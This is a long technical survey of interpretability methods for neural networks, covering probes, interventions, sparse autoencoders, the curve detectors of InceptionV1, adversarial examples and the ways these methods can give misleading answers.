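Their explanations follow a pattern that the philosopher Robert Cummins called functional analysis in 1975. It explains what a system can do by what its parts can do and how they are organised. For example, a factory can build a car because each worker can do a simpler job and the assembly line passes the work along in the right order, without which the same workers might produce nothing.

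*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. Over three layers, some units detect heads facing left while others detect heads facing right. The left and right units inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. A simpler design could look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. It might recognise many of the same dogs, so correct answers alone wouldn't reveal which design the network uses.

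### Causal role and selection

Cummins defines a part's function as its causal role, meaning what it contributes to the ability under study. Other philosophers define it as the effect that explains why the part exists. A heart's thumping sound helps doctors diagnose disease, but hearts evolved because they pump blood, so pumping is their function in this second sense.

Training selects features in a network by favouring weights that lower the loss. In the worked example, the pixel average gets weight because it predicts the label, not because it lets an attacker reverse the answer. Experiments on a trained network reveal only causal roles. To find out what training selected for, researchers also need evidence from training, such as whether a unit still develops when one of its effects no longer lowers the loss.

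A feature's causal role involves three questions that are easy to confuse and need separate tests: what activates the feature, what information it carries, and what the rest of the network does with it. Suppose a unit responds to green, grassy texture. Its activation also carries information about cows, because cows often stand on grass. Later layers might use the activation to raise the score for "cow", use it for something else, or ignore it.

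### What activates it?

The simplest method is to run the network on many images and look at those that activate the feature most strongly. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 apply each unit's weights at every position in the image, so researchers can also see which part of the image the unit responded to. The strongest examples may not be typical of what activates the feature, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from all of them.

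Ordinary photographs can still mislead, because things that occur together are hard to separate. If a unit's strongest examples are mostly clocks, it might detect clocks, circular edges, or numerals. Researchers can instead create an image by starting with noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Everything this process adds is there because it raises the activation.

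This search works like an attacker's, except that it tries to excite one unit instead of producing a wrong label, and it has no perturbation budget. On its own, it tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns, so researchers usually add constraints that favour smoother images. These constraints make the images easier to read, but they may also hide any fragile patterns that excite the unit, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for non-robust features.

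David Bau and colleagues at MIT automated the matching of units to concepts. They used photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activation was highest and compared these with the outlines of each concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the marked area is 800 pixels, a lamp covers 1,000, and 600 are in both, the score is 600 / 1,200, or 0.5. They labelled each unit with the concept it matched best, provided the score was high enough.

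Robohub's *Peering into neural networks* reports Bau's finding that, in a network trained to recognise scenes, random combinations of units matched roughly 80% fewer concepts than single units did. Szegedy and colleagues found that images exciting a random direction have as much in common as those exciting a single unit. These findings seem to conflict, but the two teams used different tests, and a group of images can look alike without matching any concept on a fixed list. Carefully chosen directions may do better than either units or random combinations, so Bau's result doesn't show that units are the best features to study.

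### What information does it carry?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations, h, to predict some property of the image, such as whether it contains a curve:

prediction = wᵀh + b

The network's own weights stay fixed, and only the probe's parameters, w and b, change. If the probe works on new images, the layer carries information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Sometimes one unit is enough. In a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a single unit's activation showed whether the review was positive.

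A probe can succeed even if the network didn't compute the property. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) recommends checking whether an equally simple probe could read the property from the raw input. If it could, the information was already easy to read there. The pixel average fails this check because it is a weighted sum of pixels. Reading it from a later layer would show at most that the network had preserved it.

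A probe also does not show that the network uses the information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it important to check this with interventions, in which researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### What does the rest of the network do with it?

Ablation is the simplest intervention. Researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many images, and see how the output changes. This tests whether the network needs the component for a given task.

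An interchange intervention tests what information a component passes on. Researchers run the network on one image and record the component's activation. They then run the network on a second image, replace the component's activation with the recorded one, and let the later layers run as usual. If the component carries the orientation of a curve, the network should behave as if the curve in the second image had the same orientation as the curve in the first.

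The worked example shows why the choice of intervention matters. Suppose a network has two internal features, A and B. A is the pixel average, rescaled to be +1 for a typical image in the first class and −1 for a typical image in the second. B is the extra input, which is either +1 or −1. The network computes 2A + B and answers "first class" if the result is positive. The table covers one image from the first class and ignores the attack's tiny effect on B.

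| What the researcher does | A | B | 2A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the original image | +1 | +1 | 3 | First class |
| Ablates A | 0 | +1 | 1 | First class |
| Takes A from an image of the second class | −1 | +1 | −1 | Second class |
| Runs an attacked version of the image | −1 | +1 | −1 | Second class |
| Runs the attacked version but restores A | +1 | +1 | 3 | First class |

Swapping A flips the answer, which shows that the network relies on A even when B favors a different answer. Ablating A can miss this reliance, because B is enough to get the answer right and the answer doesn't change. Swapping can also locate an attack, as in the last row. If restoring one internal feature to its original value also restores the correct answer, the attack worked through that feature.

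Steering tests what happens when there is more or less of something. Researchers add a multiple α of a direction d to a layer's activations,

h′ = h + αd

and watch how the output changes as α grows. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, steer an image generator, SDXL, along curved paths as well as straight ones, because a single straight direction may not capture every way in which a concept can vary.

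Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues did this with language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their methods amplifies a feature and records which words become more or less likely. The resulting descriptions captured the feature's effects better than descriptions based on the text that activates it, and combining the two worked best. For an image classifier, researchers could amplify a feature and list the labels whose scores change most.

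### Tracing a circuit

To explain how a network builds a feature, researchers trace its connections to earlier features. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each product wᵢaᵢ is one earlier unit's contribution, called its attribution. Suppose a picture of a clock activates the unit. An earlier unit that responds to curves, with an activation of 5 and a weight of 2, contributes 10, while one that responds to numerals, with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.1, contributes only 0.8. The clock's curved rim then explains the response much better than the numerals do, even if the images that activate the unit most strongly are all clocks.

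The weights are the same for every image, while the attributions are specific to one response. Both are easy to compute between neighbouring layers, but the number of paths grows quickly as the layers get further apart. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) score how sensitive later units are to earlier ones and build circuits from the strongest links. They found 20 circuits in a ResNet-50 for one photograph.

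Researchers can also delete connections, keeping only those needed to preserve a unit's response. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies this to a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The connections needed to preserve its response to terriers differed from those needed for cylinders. As a control, the researchers mixed the two kinds of image, split them at random and repeated the procedure. Both halves required much the same connections, so the earlier difference came from the kind of image and not from the pruning method.

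A pruned circuit can also score higher than the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measures how well a circuit can stand in for the full network's response to a category. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% of connections, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that pruning removes inhibition between competing pathways. If so, the pruned circuit leaves out part of how the real network is organised, and its higher score doesn't make it a better explanation.

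### Finding directions to study

Units are often poor starting points because many respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sparse autoencoders search for better candidates. They approximate a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each d is a direction from a large dictionary and each f is its strength on the current image. A common version of the training minimises

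‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the approximation and the strengths are never negative. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most strengths at zero. A larger λ leads to fewer active directions but a less accurate reconstruction.

The autoencoder only produces candidate directions. Researchers still have to use the methods above to find out what activates each one and what the network does with it.

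### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough application of these methods is to ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) argues that each unit detects curves at a different orientation. The argument consists of four claims: that the units respond to curves and not to something that accompanies them, that they respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

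Optimised images and attribution both support the first claim. The optimised images always contained curves, even when the researchers rewarded the search for producing different kinds of picture. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit, 3b:379, showed clocks, but attribution traced these responses to earlier units that respond to curves.

To look for a second function in unit 3b:379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the unit responded to them. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and patches with no curve. The unit responded most strongly to curves. It tended to respond more weakly to flat or broken curves, and it was inhibited by curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation.

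However, the unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to patches without an obvious curve. When responses are weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and note that attribution pictures often revealed subtle curves that the labeller had missed. But these pictures show what the contributing units usually respond to, so they will contain a curve even if one of those units is reacting to noise. The evidence against a second function is therefore strong for large responses and much less clear for small ones.

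The researchers used artificial drawings to vary one property at a time. Simple curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded to sharp angles if one side lined up with the curve that produced the strongest response. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the angle. This suggests that the units respond to various shapes with the right orientation, but more strongly to curves.

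For the fourth claim, the researchers took photographs that excited one unit and rotated them. As that unit's response faded, the unit for the next orientation began to respond. Using drawings, they found that the units covered the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues noted that other units, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

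Olah and colleagues add evidence from the connections between units, which these tests don't examine. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. For simple detectors with a similar orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, so the later unit responds to short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. For simple detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along that path are negative. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. In the following layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

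As a last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built curve detectors by hand in *Curve Circuits* (2021), setting the weights of a small network based on what they had learned from InceptionV1. These detectors responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. The test is demanding because a misunderstanding of the circuit could easily have produced units that respond to the wrong thing. The result shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to detect curves, although InceptionV1 also has many smaller connections that the explanation leaves out.

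The case is convincing mainly because the methods have different weaknesses. Drawings avoid the misleading correlations in photographs, but they are unlike the training images. The hand-sorted patches avoid that problem because they come from real photographs, and examining the weights doesn't require choosing test images. There is less evidence about what the network uses the detectors for. The connections show which later units receive their output, but none of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues list includes a measurement of how much the detectors affect the final label. Ablation or interchange interventions could provide one.

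The detectors also respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve, like the teeth of a comb, but the origin of this response is unknown. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that it may help the network because many real curves have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The response would have the same causal role either way, but training would have selected for it only if it helped the network.

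### One curve feature or many?

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 and found directions that respond to curves at several of the orientations that no single unit represented. The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to curves at two orientations into three directions: one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton increased λ, the third direction's strongest responses shrank and those of the other two grew. The double response therefore depends partly on how the researcher sets up the autoencoder.

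Fel and colleagues argue that even the improved list of curve detectors is misleading. Orientation varies continuously, like a position on a circle, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to divide it into slices. Their method instead groups directions into blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole. In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation.

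They then measured how the block's activations changed as a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees. Three repeating patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The first (59%) completes one cycle per full turn, the second (18%) completes two, and the third (12%) completes three. The second pattern therefore has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down, which may explain why some of the network's units respond to two opposite orientations.

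Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate slices are an artefact of the autoencoder. Their own method also relies on an assumption, that features come in blocks. They tested it on artificial data that they had generated to fit the block model. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. Blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model. This result is more informative because the researchers did not choose DINOv3's structure.

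A compact description of a layer's activations doesn't show how later layers use them. For example, a circle detector has to detect a curve bending one way at the top and another bending the opposite way at the bottom, so it must distinguish orientations even if they all belong to one continuous feature. Dividing that feature into separate ranges of orientation may be a poor description of how the layer stores curves but a reasonable description of what the next layer uses.

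The tests also work on other network architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the drawn-curve test to features in vision transformers. The researchers put a curve in each patch of an image, vary its angle and curvature, and record each feature's strongest response at every angle.

### How adversarial training changes units

Cammarata and colleagues call the curve detectors "fragile and non-robust" because barely visible changes to a drawn curve's angle or curvature can shift a response by several standard deviations. They found the same problem in simpler units nearer the input. This shows that the units are sensitive, but not that they are non-robust features by the standard definition. A shift of three standard deviations hardly matters if the response started at 24 standard deviations. A proper test would alter images adversarially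 to change the unit's response, then check whether the response still predicts a label such as "contains a curve at this orientation".

Researchers could run the same tests on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one to see whether both have curve detectors and whether adversarial training makes the responses to drawn curves smoother. Cammarata and colleagues ask whether the preference for comb-like lines persists in robust networks. If it disappeared there, this would suggest a connection with fragile patterns, but it would not prove that the preference had helped ordinary networks classify images.

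The evidence on real networks is less specific. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adversarial training changes weights only slightly, which suggests that many units keep their main function. Gorton and Lewis cite earlier work in which the units of adversarially trained networks corresponded more clearly to things people recognise. Optimised images could exaggerate that difference. An ordinary unit might respond to dog ears in photographs and also to some faint pattern that rarely occurs at full strength. Its optimised image would look strange because it would contain the pattern at full strength, even though the unit detects dog ears well in practice. Testing both kinds of network on photographs with outlined objects, as in Bau's method, would help show how much of the difference comes from the optimised images.

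Gorton and Lewis also drew diagrams of which features interfere in two of their toy networks. In the ordinary network, an attack activated many interfering features that the original input did not activate. In the adversarially trained network, the original and attacked inputs both activated only a few.

### What an adversarial example changes inside

Gorton and Lewis found that a many-step attack on a ResNet-18 sharply increases the number of active dictionary directions only in the last stage. The table gives their counts for each stage, averaged over 100,000 images.

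| Stage | Original images | Single-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The single-step attack has its largest relative effect near the input, and the many-step attack has its largest effect at the end. This makes sense if repeated steps find changes that later layers amplify. But the table has no column for random noise of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the increase is specific to attacks. The totals also don't show which directions became active, or whether any of them affected the label.

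Stevinson and colleagues identified which class directions an attack affects in the last layer. In one example, an attack that made a vision transformer label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". These side effects matched predictions based on the overlaps between the class directions. In transformers without a narrow layer, they increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

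Their synthetic task allowed a more direct intervention, in which they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not alter that class's inputs. Changing the arrangement of internal features therefore changed which inputs the attacks altered. This is stronger evidence that the arrangement plays a causal role than a correlation between the two would be.

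To study features below the last layer, Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on a 12-layer version of CLIP. The dictionary had 49,152 directions for activations of 768 numbers. They compared 10,000 images with attacked versions (with a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5/255) and with randomly perturbed versions.

They first checked whether the autoencoders preserved the attack. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the model still classified 99% of the original images correctly and only 1% to 2% of the attacked ones. At layer 11, the figures were 86% and 11%. The dictionary directions therefore seem to capture what makes the attack work, although some of it is lost at layer 11. This conclusion depends on how much of the layer they replaced. A vision transformer processes the image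 patches alongside a separate summary of the whole image. If they replaced only the summary, the attack could have reached later layers through the patches without passing through the autoencoder.

Stevinson and colleagues then compared how many directions are active before and after an attack, how strongly they are active, and how much the two active sets overlap. They present this comparison as preliminary. Neither their study nor the one by Gorton and Lewis shows that an attack on an image classifier works through an identified feature below the last layer.

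Researchers could use existing methods to test each dictionary direction for usefulness and robustness, and so list the useful non-robust features that the network computes. To find out which of these features matter, they could run the network on attacked images, restore one direction at a time to its strength on the original image, and count how often the correct label returns, as in the last row of the two-feature example. If an attack works through thousands of slight changes, restoring any single direction will have little effect, and researchers would have to restore and explain directions in groups.

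## When do these methods give a wrong answer?

Every method for studying internal features can produce a convincing but wrong result. Researchers have found many of these failures by testing methods on cases where they already knew the correct result, such as a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel. In an ordinary network this map often looks like noise, so researchers invented methods that give cleaner maps. One of them, Guided Backprop, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels.

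In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. The plain gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps stayed much the same, even when every weight was random. They also looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

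In the other control, the team shuffled the training labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero for such a network.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. When the weights of several layers were randomised, the outline of a bird stayed visible in these methods' maps, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. The outline survives because it comes from the image. In a picture of a digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and the map always has the shape of the digit.

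A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. The check has since become common. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports it for its own network's maps. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, so the map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

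### Pictures of the wrong thing

The images that researchers optimise to excite a unit can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that the optimisation produces. The new unit A combines them roughly like this, where k is a large number:

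B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

Feature visualisation can mislead because a network can be altered so that a unit responds normally to photographs but produces a different output during the optimisation that creates the visualisation. The visualisation can then show any chosen picture, including the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

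Few people would tamper with a network like this, so the team also tested an ordinary one, InceptionV1. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. The team scaled the similarity between activations so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

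A unit's most and least activating images provably cannot guarantee even a rough prediction of its response to other images. For almost any unit, there is another with the same two extreme images that responds very differently to other images. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often these images mislead in practice.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images too. Looking at real images would reveal the problem with the doughnut unit, because the photographs that activate it most strongly show feathers.

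### Probes that find too much or too little

A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how a probe can find information that the network never uses. The network takes one number, x, and has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

which always equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output. The control is to change h₁ and see that nothing happens.

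A probe's answer may also come from indirect clues. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model choosing between paths in a simple text-based world also represents the paths it does not take. The probe's paired accuracy was 2.0%, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Further analysis showed that the design leaked information about the target, because a probe that could identify the chosen path could find the target by elimination. After Sion fixed the leak, accuracy on a new version of the test was 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

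A probe may fail because it is too weak, even if the network has the information. Suppose a network uses whether exactly one of two units is on (XOR). A linear probe can be right on at most three of the four on/off combinations, even if the network uses the property on every input. A more flexible probe would get all four right, but it could be computing XOR itself. A sensible control for a failed probe is to try the same kind of probe on a property that the layer is known to contain in a similar form.

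### Interpretable features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each direction the autoencoders found, based on the text that activated it, and then scored how well the description predicted which words would activate that direction. In many settings, descriptions for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

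The examples suggest why the random models scored above chance. One direction in these models responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small". A random network still produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so it has features that are easy to describe even though it has learned nothing. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random input, the scores fell almost to chance.

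In the trained models, but not in the random ones, the directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained network, not that they find nothing. An untrained image network also preserves much of its input, so the same control would be worth running on the image autoencoders discussed earlier.

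Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They set either its directions or the patterns that activate them to random values and kept those fixed, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The table compares these versions with fully trained autoencoders on real language models.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
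|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still change the partly random directions substantially. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length one could have a learned component of length up to 0.6. The comparison shows that these tests are easy to pass, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders are no better than chance.

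Tests on artificial data give more direct evidence because the researchers knew the true features. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered almost none of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

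TopK autoencoders that succeed on artificial data may still be unreliable on real networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs, and TopK autoencoders varied more than an older design. Repeating the training is an easy control, and a feature that appears in only one run needs other evidence before anyone treats it as part of the network.

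### Labels that one word can change

A feature may not always match its label, even when the label is sensible. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) in a text to alter which of the autoencoder's directions were active. In their main test, on the model Gemma 2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the active directions stayed the same after the attack. When the attack aimed to match the directions of an unrelated text, the overlap with that text's directions nearly doubled.

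Li and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had changed the language model's own representation. They trained probes on the model's activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the autoencoder's description is more fragile than the model's representation.

That comparison is uneven because the probe tests one broad property and the autoencoder lists many narrow ones. Most of the texts had fewer than 30 tokens, so a new word could change the topic while leaving a harmful request harmful. A better control replaced one word with a synonym, which hardly changes the meaning. The synonym still removed about 30% of the active directions, although it never switched on or off any of the directions the researchers were tracking.

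An autoencoder's direction is a function of the input, so it can itself be a non-robust feature. Anyone using a dictionary to explain an adversarial image should therefore check whether the attack changed what the network relies on or only the dictionary's description of it.

### Patching a dormant pathway

Interventions should avoid many of these problems because they test what the network does. But Makelov and colleagues showed that interventions can mislead when researchers replace a single direction instead of a whole component. Their example is a three-unit network that receives an input of 1 while part of its hidden layer is replaced with the value it would have for an input of 5.

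| What is replaced | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only h₃ normally carries x to the output, but the patch in the last row seems to show that the network carries x along a direction made of h₁ and h₂. The two inputs have different values along this direction because of h₁, which is disconnected from the output. Moving along the direction also changes h₂, which is always zero on ordinary inputs but has a large weight, so the patch affects the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

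The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Makelov and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". They used gradient descent to find a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference, which is suspicious because the layer includes that direction.

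Their control was to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. If the direction were the real pathway, this should make little difference. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction at another point in the network, where earlier work had placed the signal, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (More than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

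Searching for a direction that changes the answer is much like searching for an adversarial example, because gradient descent will use any route that works. When researchers try to locate an attack inside an image classifier, restoring a direction may restore the correct label either because the attack worked through that direction or because the repair activated a dormant pathway. They would need the same control to distinguish these explanations.

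### Several explanations that fit equally well

Several different explanations of the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

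The number is so high partly because the same activations can be interpreted as different functions. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the unit computes OR, but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000.

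Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, and XOR has only four inputs, so there is little data to rule out alternatives. Training the network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But part of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which the search can return a substantially different circuit when its examples are replaced with equivalent ones. Repeating the search on fresh examples is therefore a basic control.

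Researchers have even more freedom if they may use any function to match activations to the steps of an algorithm. Suppose a hidden layer only copies two inputs, a and b, and a later layer computes their XOR. A researcher could claim that the hidden layer already computes the XOR, define the supposed variable as "a XOR b", and change it by replacing the copied pair with a pair that has the opposite XOR. The output would change as predicted every time, so the claim would get a perfect score, even though the matching function computed the XOR and the hidden layer only copied the inputs. The same trick can fit many other algorithms, as long as the layer preserves enough of the input.

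*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists overly permissive matching of this kind among the known problems with such explanations. Allowing only linear functions would rule out the XOR claim, but it would also exclude features that a network stores in a more complicated way. A fairer control is to test how well the same kind of function can match the algorithm to an untrained network.

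### The preference for clean pictures

A problem specific to non-robust features is that methods designed to give human-friendly explanations may hide them, even though they help the network predict. Ilyas and colleagues warned of this in 2019 and argued that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on such features.

Smoothing an optimised image can hide a non-robust feature. Suppose that in one class, the pixels are 0.01 brighter than usual on the black squares of a fine checkerboard and 0.01 darker on the white squares, and that the other class has the reverse. A feature that adds the pixels on the black squares and subtracts those on the white squares predicts the class as well as the pixel average did, and is just as fragile. Its optimised image is a checkerboard. Smoothing that image by averaging each block of two by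 two pixels cancels the pattern exactly and leaves plain grey. If the unit also responds to dogs' ears, the smoothed image will show only ears and will look like a better explanation than the original.

Other methods also favour clean results. Bau's method matches units to a list of concepts that people have outlined in photographs, so it cannot name a pattern that people don't see. Automatic scores are higher for directions that are easy to describe. Training puts little pressure on an autoencoder to include a faint feature, because leaving out a feature that varies a tenth as much as another adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error. However, the network may amplify a fragile pattern before it reaches the autoencoder. In the tests on CLIP described earlier, attacks still worked after researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so at least in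 that case the autoencoder preserved what the attacks used.

Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for features like the checkerboard, which anyone can understand once a researcher has made it visible. It is more plausible for a feature that pools thousands of weak signals and has no simple description. Ilyas and colleagues propose building human preferences into training, as adversarial training partly does. That makes the network's pictures clearer, but the pictures describe the new network, so someone who keeps using the original one learns little from them.

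Researchers could measure this bias by adding a fragile pattern, such as a faint checkerboard, to every photograph of a dog in a training set. After attacking the trained network to confirm that it uses the pattern, they could check which methods reveal it.

### How defenders reply

Many of these failures were reported along with a control that detects them, and some methods pass these controls. For example, plain gradients depend on the model's weights, and the direction where earlier work had located the signal in GPT-2 passed Makelov and colleagues' test.

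Some researchers question whether an explanation has to be unique. Paulo and Belrose treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses. According to Méloux and colleagues, a 2024 reply to Makelov's team argued that a patched direction is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model. This is reasonable when the goal is to change a model's behaviour, but it is a poor defence when researchers want to find out which features an attack exploited, because a direction that works through a dormant pathway would identify the wrong ones.

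Confirmed predictions made in advance are stronger evidence than a good fit. He et al. registered claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism in seven language models, then tested the claims with new interventions. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using a procedure that limits the rate of false confirmations. Their circuit claims concerned how many attention heads (components that move information between words) were enough to carry a piece of information. Claims about which algorithm those heads carry out are harder to settle, for the reasons the XOR network illustrates.

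Agreement between methods is another defence, but it is weaker evidence when the methods share a weakness. Guided Backprop and maps that multiply gradients by pixel values can both show the same bird's outline when much of the network has random weights, because both take the outline from the photograph. The methods researchers used on the curve detectors had different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence.

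## Can networks with the same score work differently inside?

Two classifiers can get the same test score by using different features. In the worked example from the first section, a classifier that averages 271 of the 3,072 pixel values is right about 95% of the time on unmodified images, and so is one that uses only the extra input. An attack that shifts every pixel value by 0.02 cuts the first classifier's accuracy to 5% but leaves the second's at 95%.

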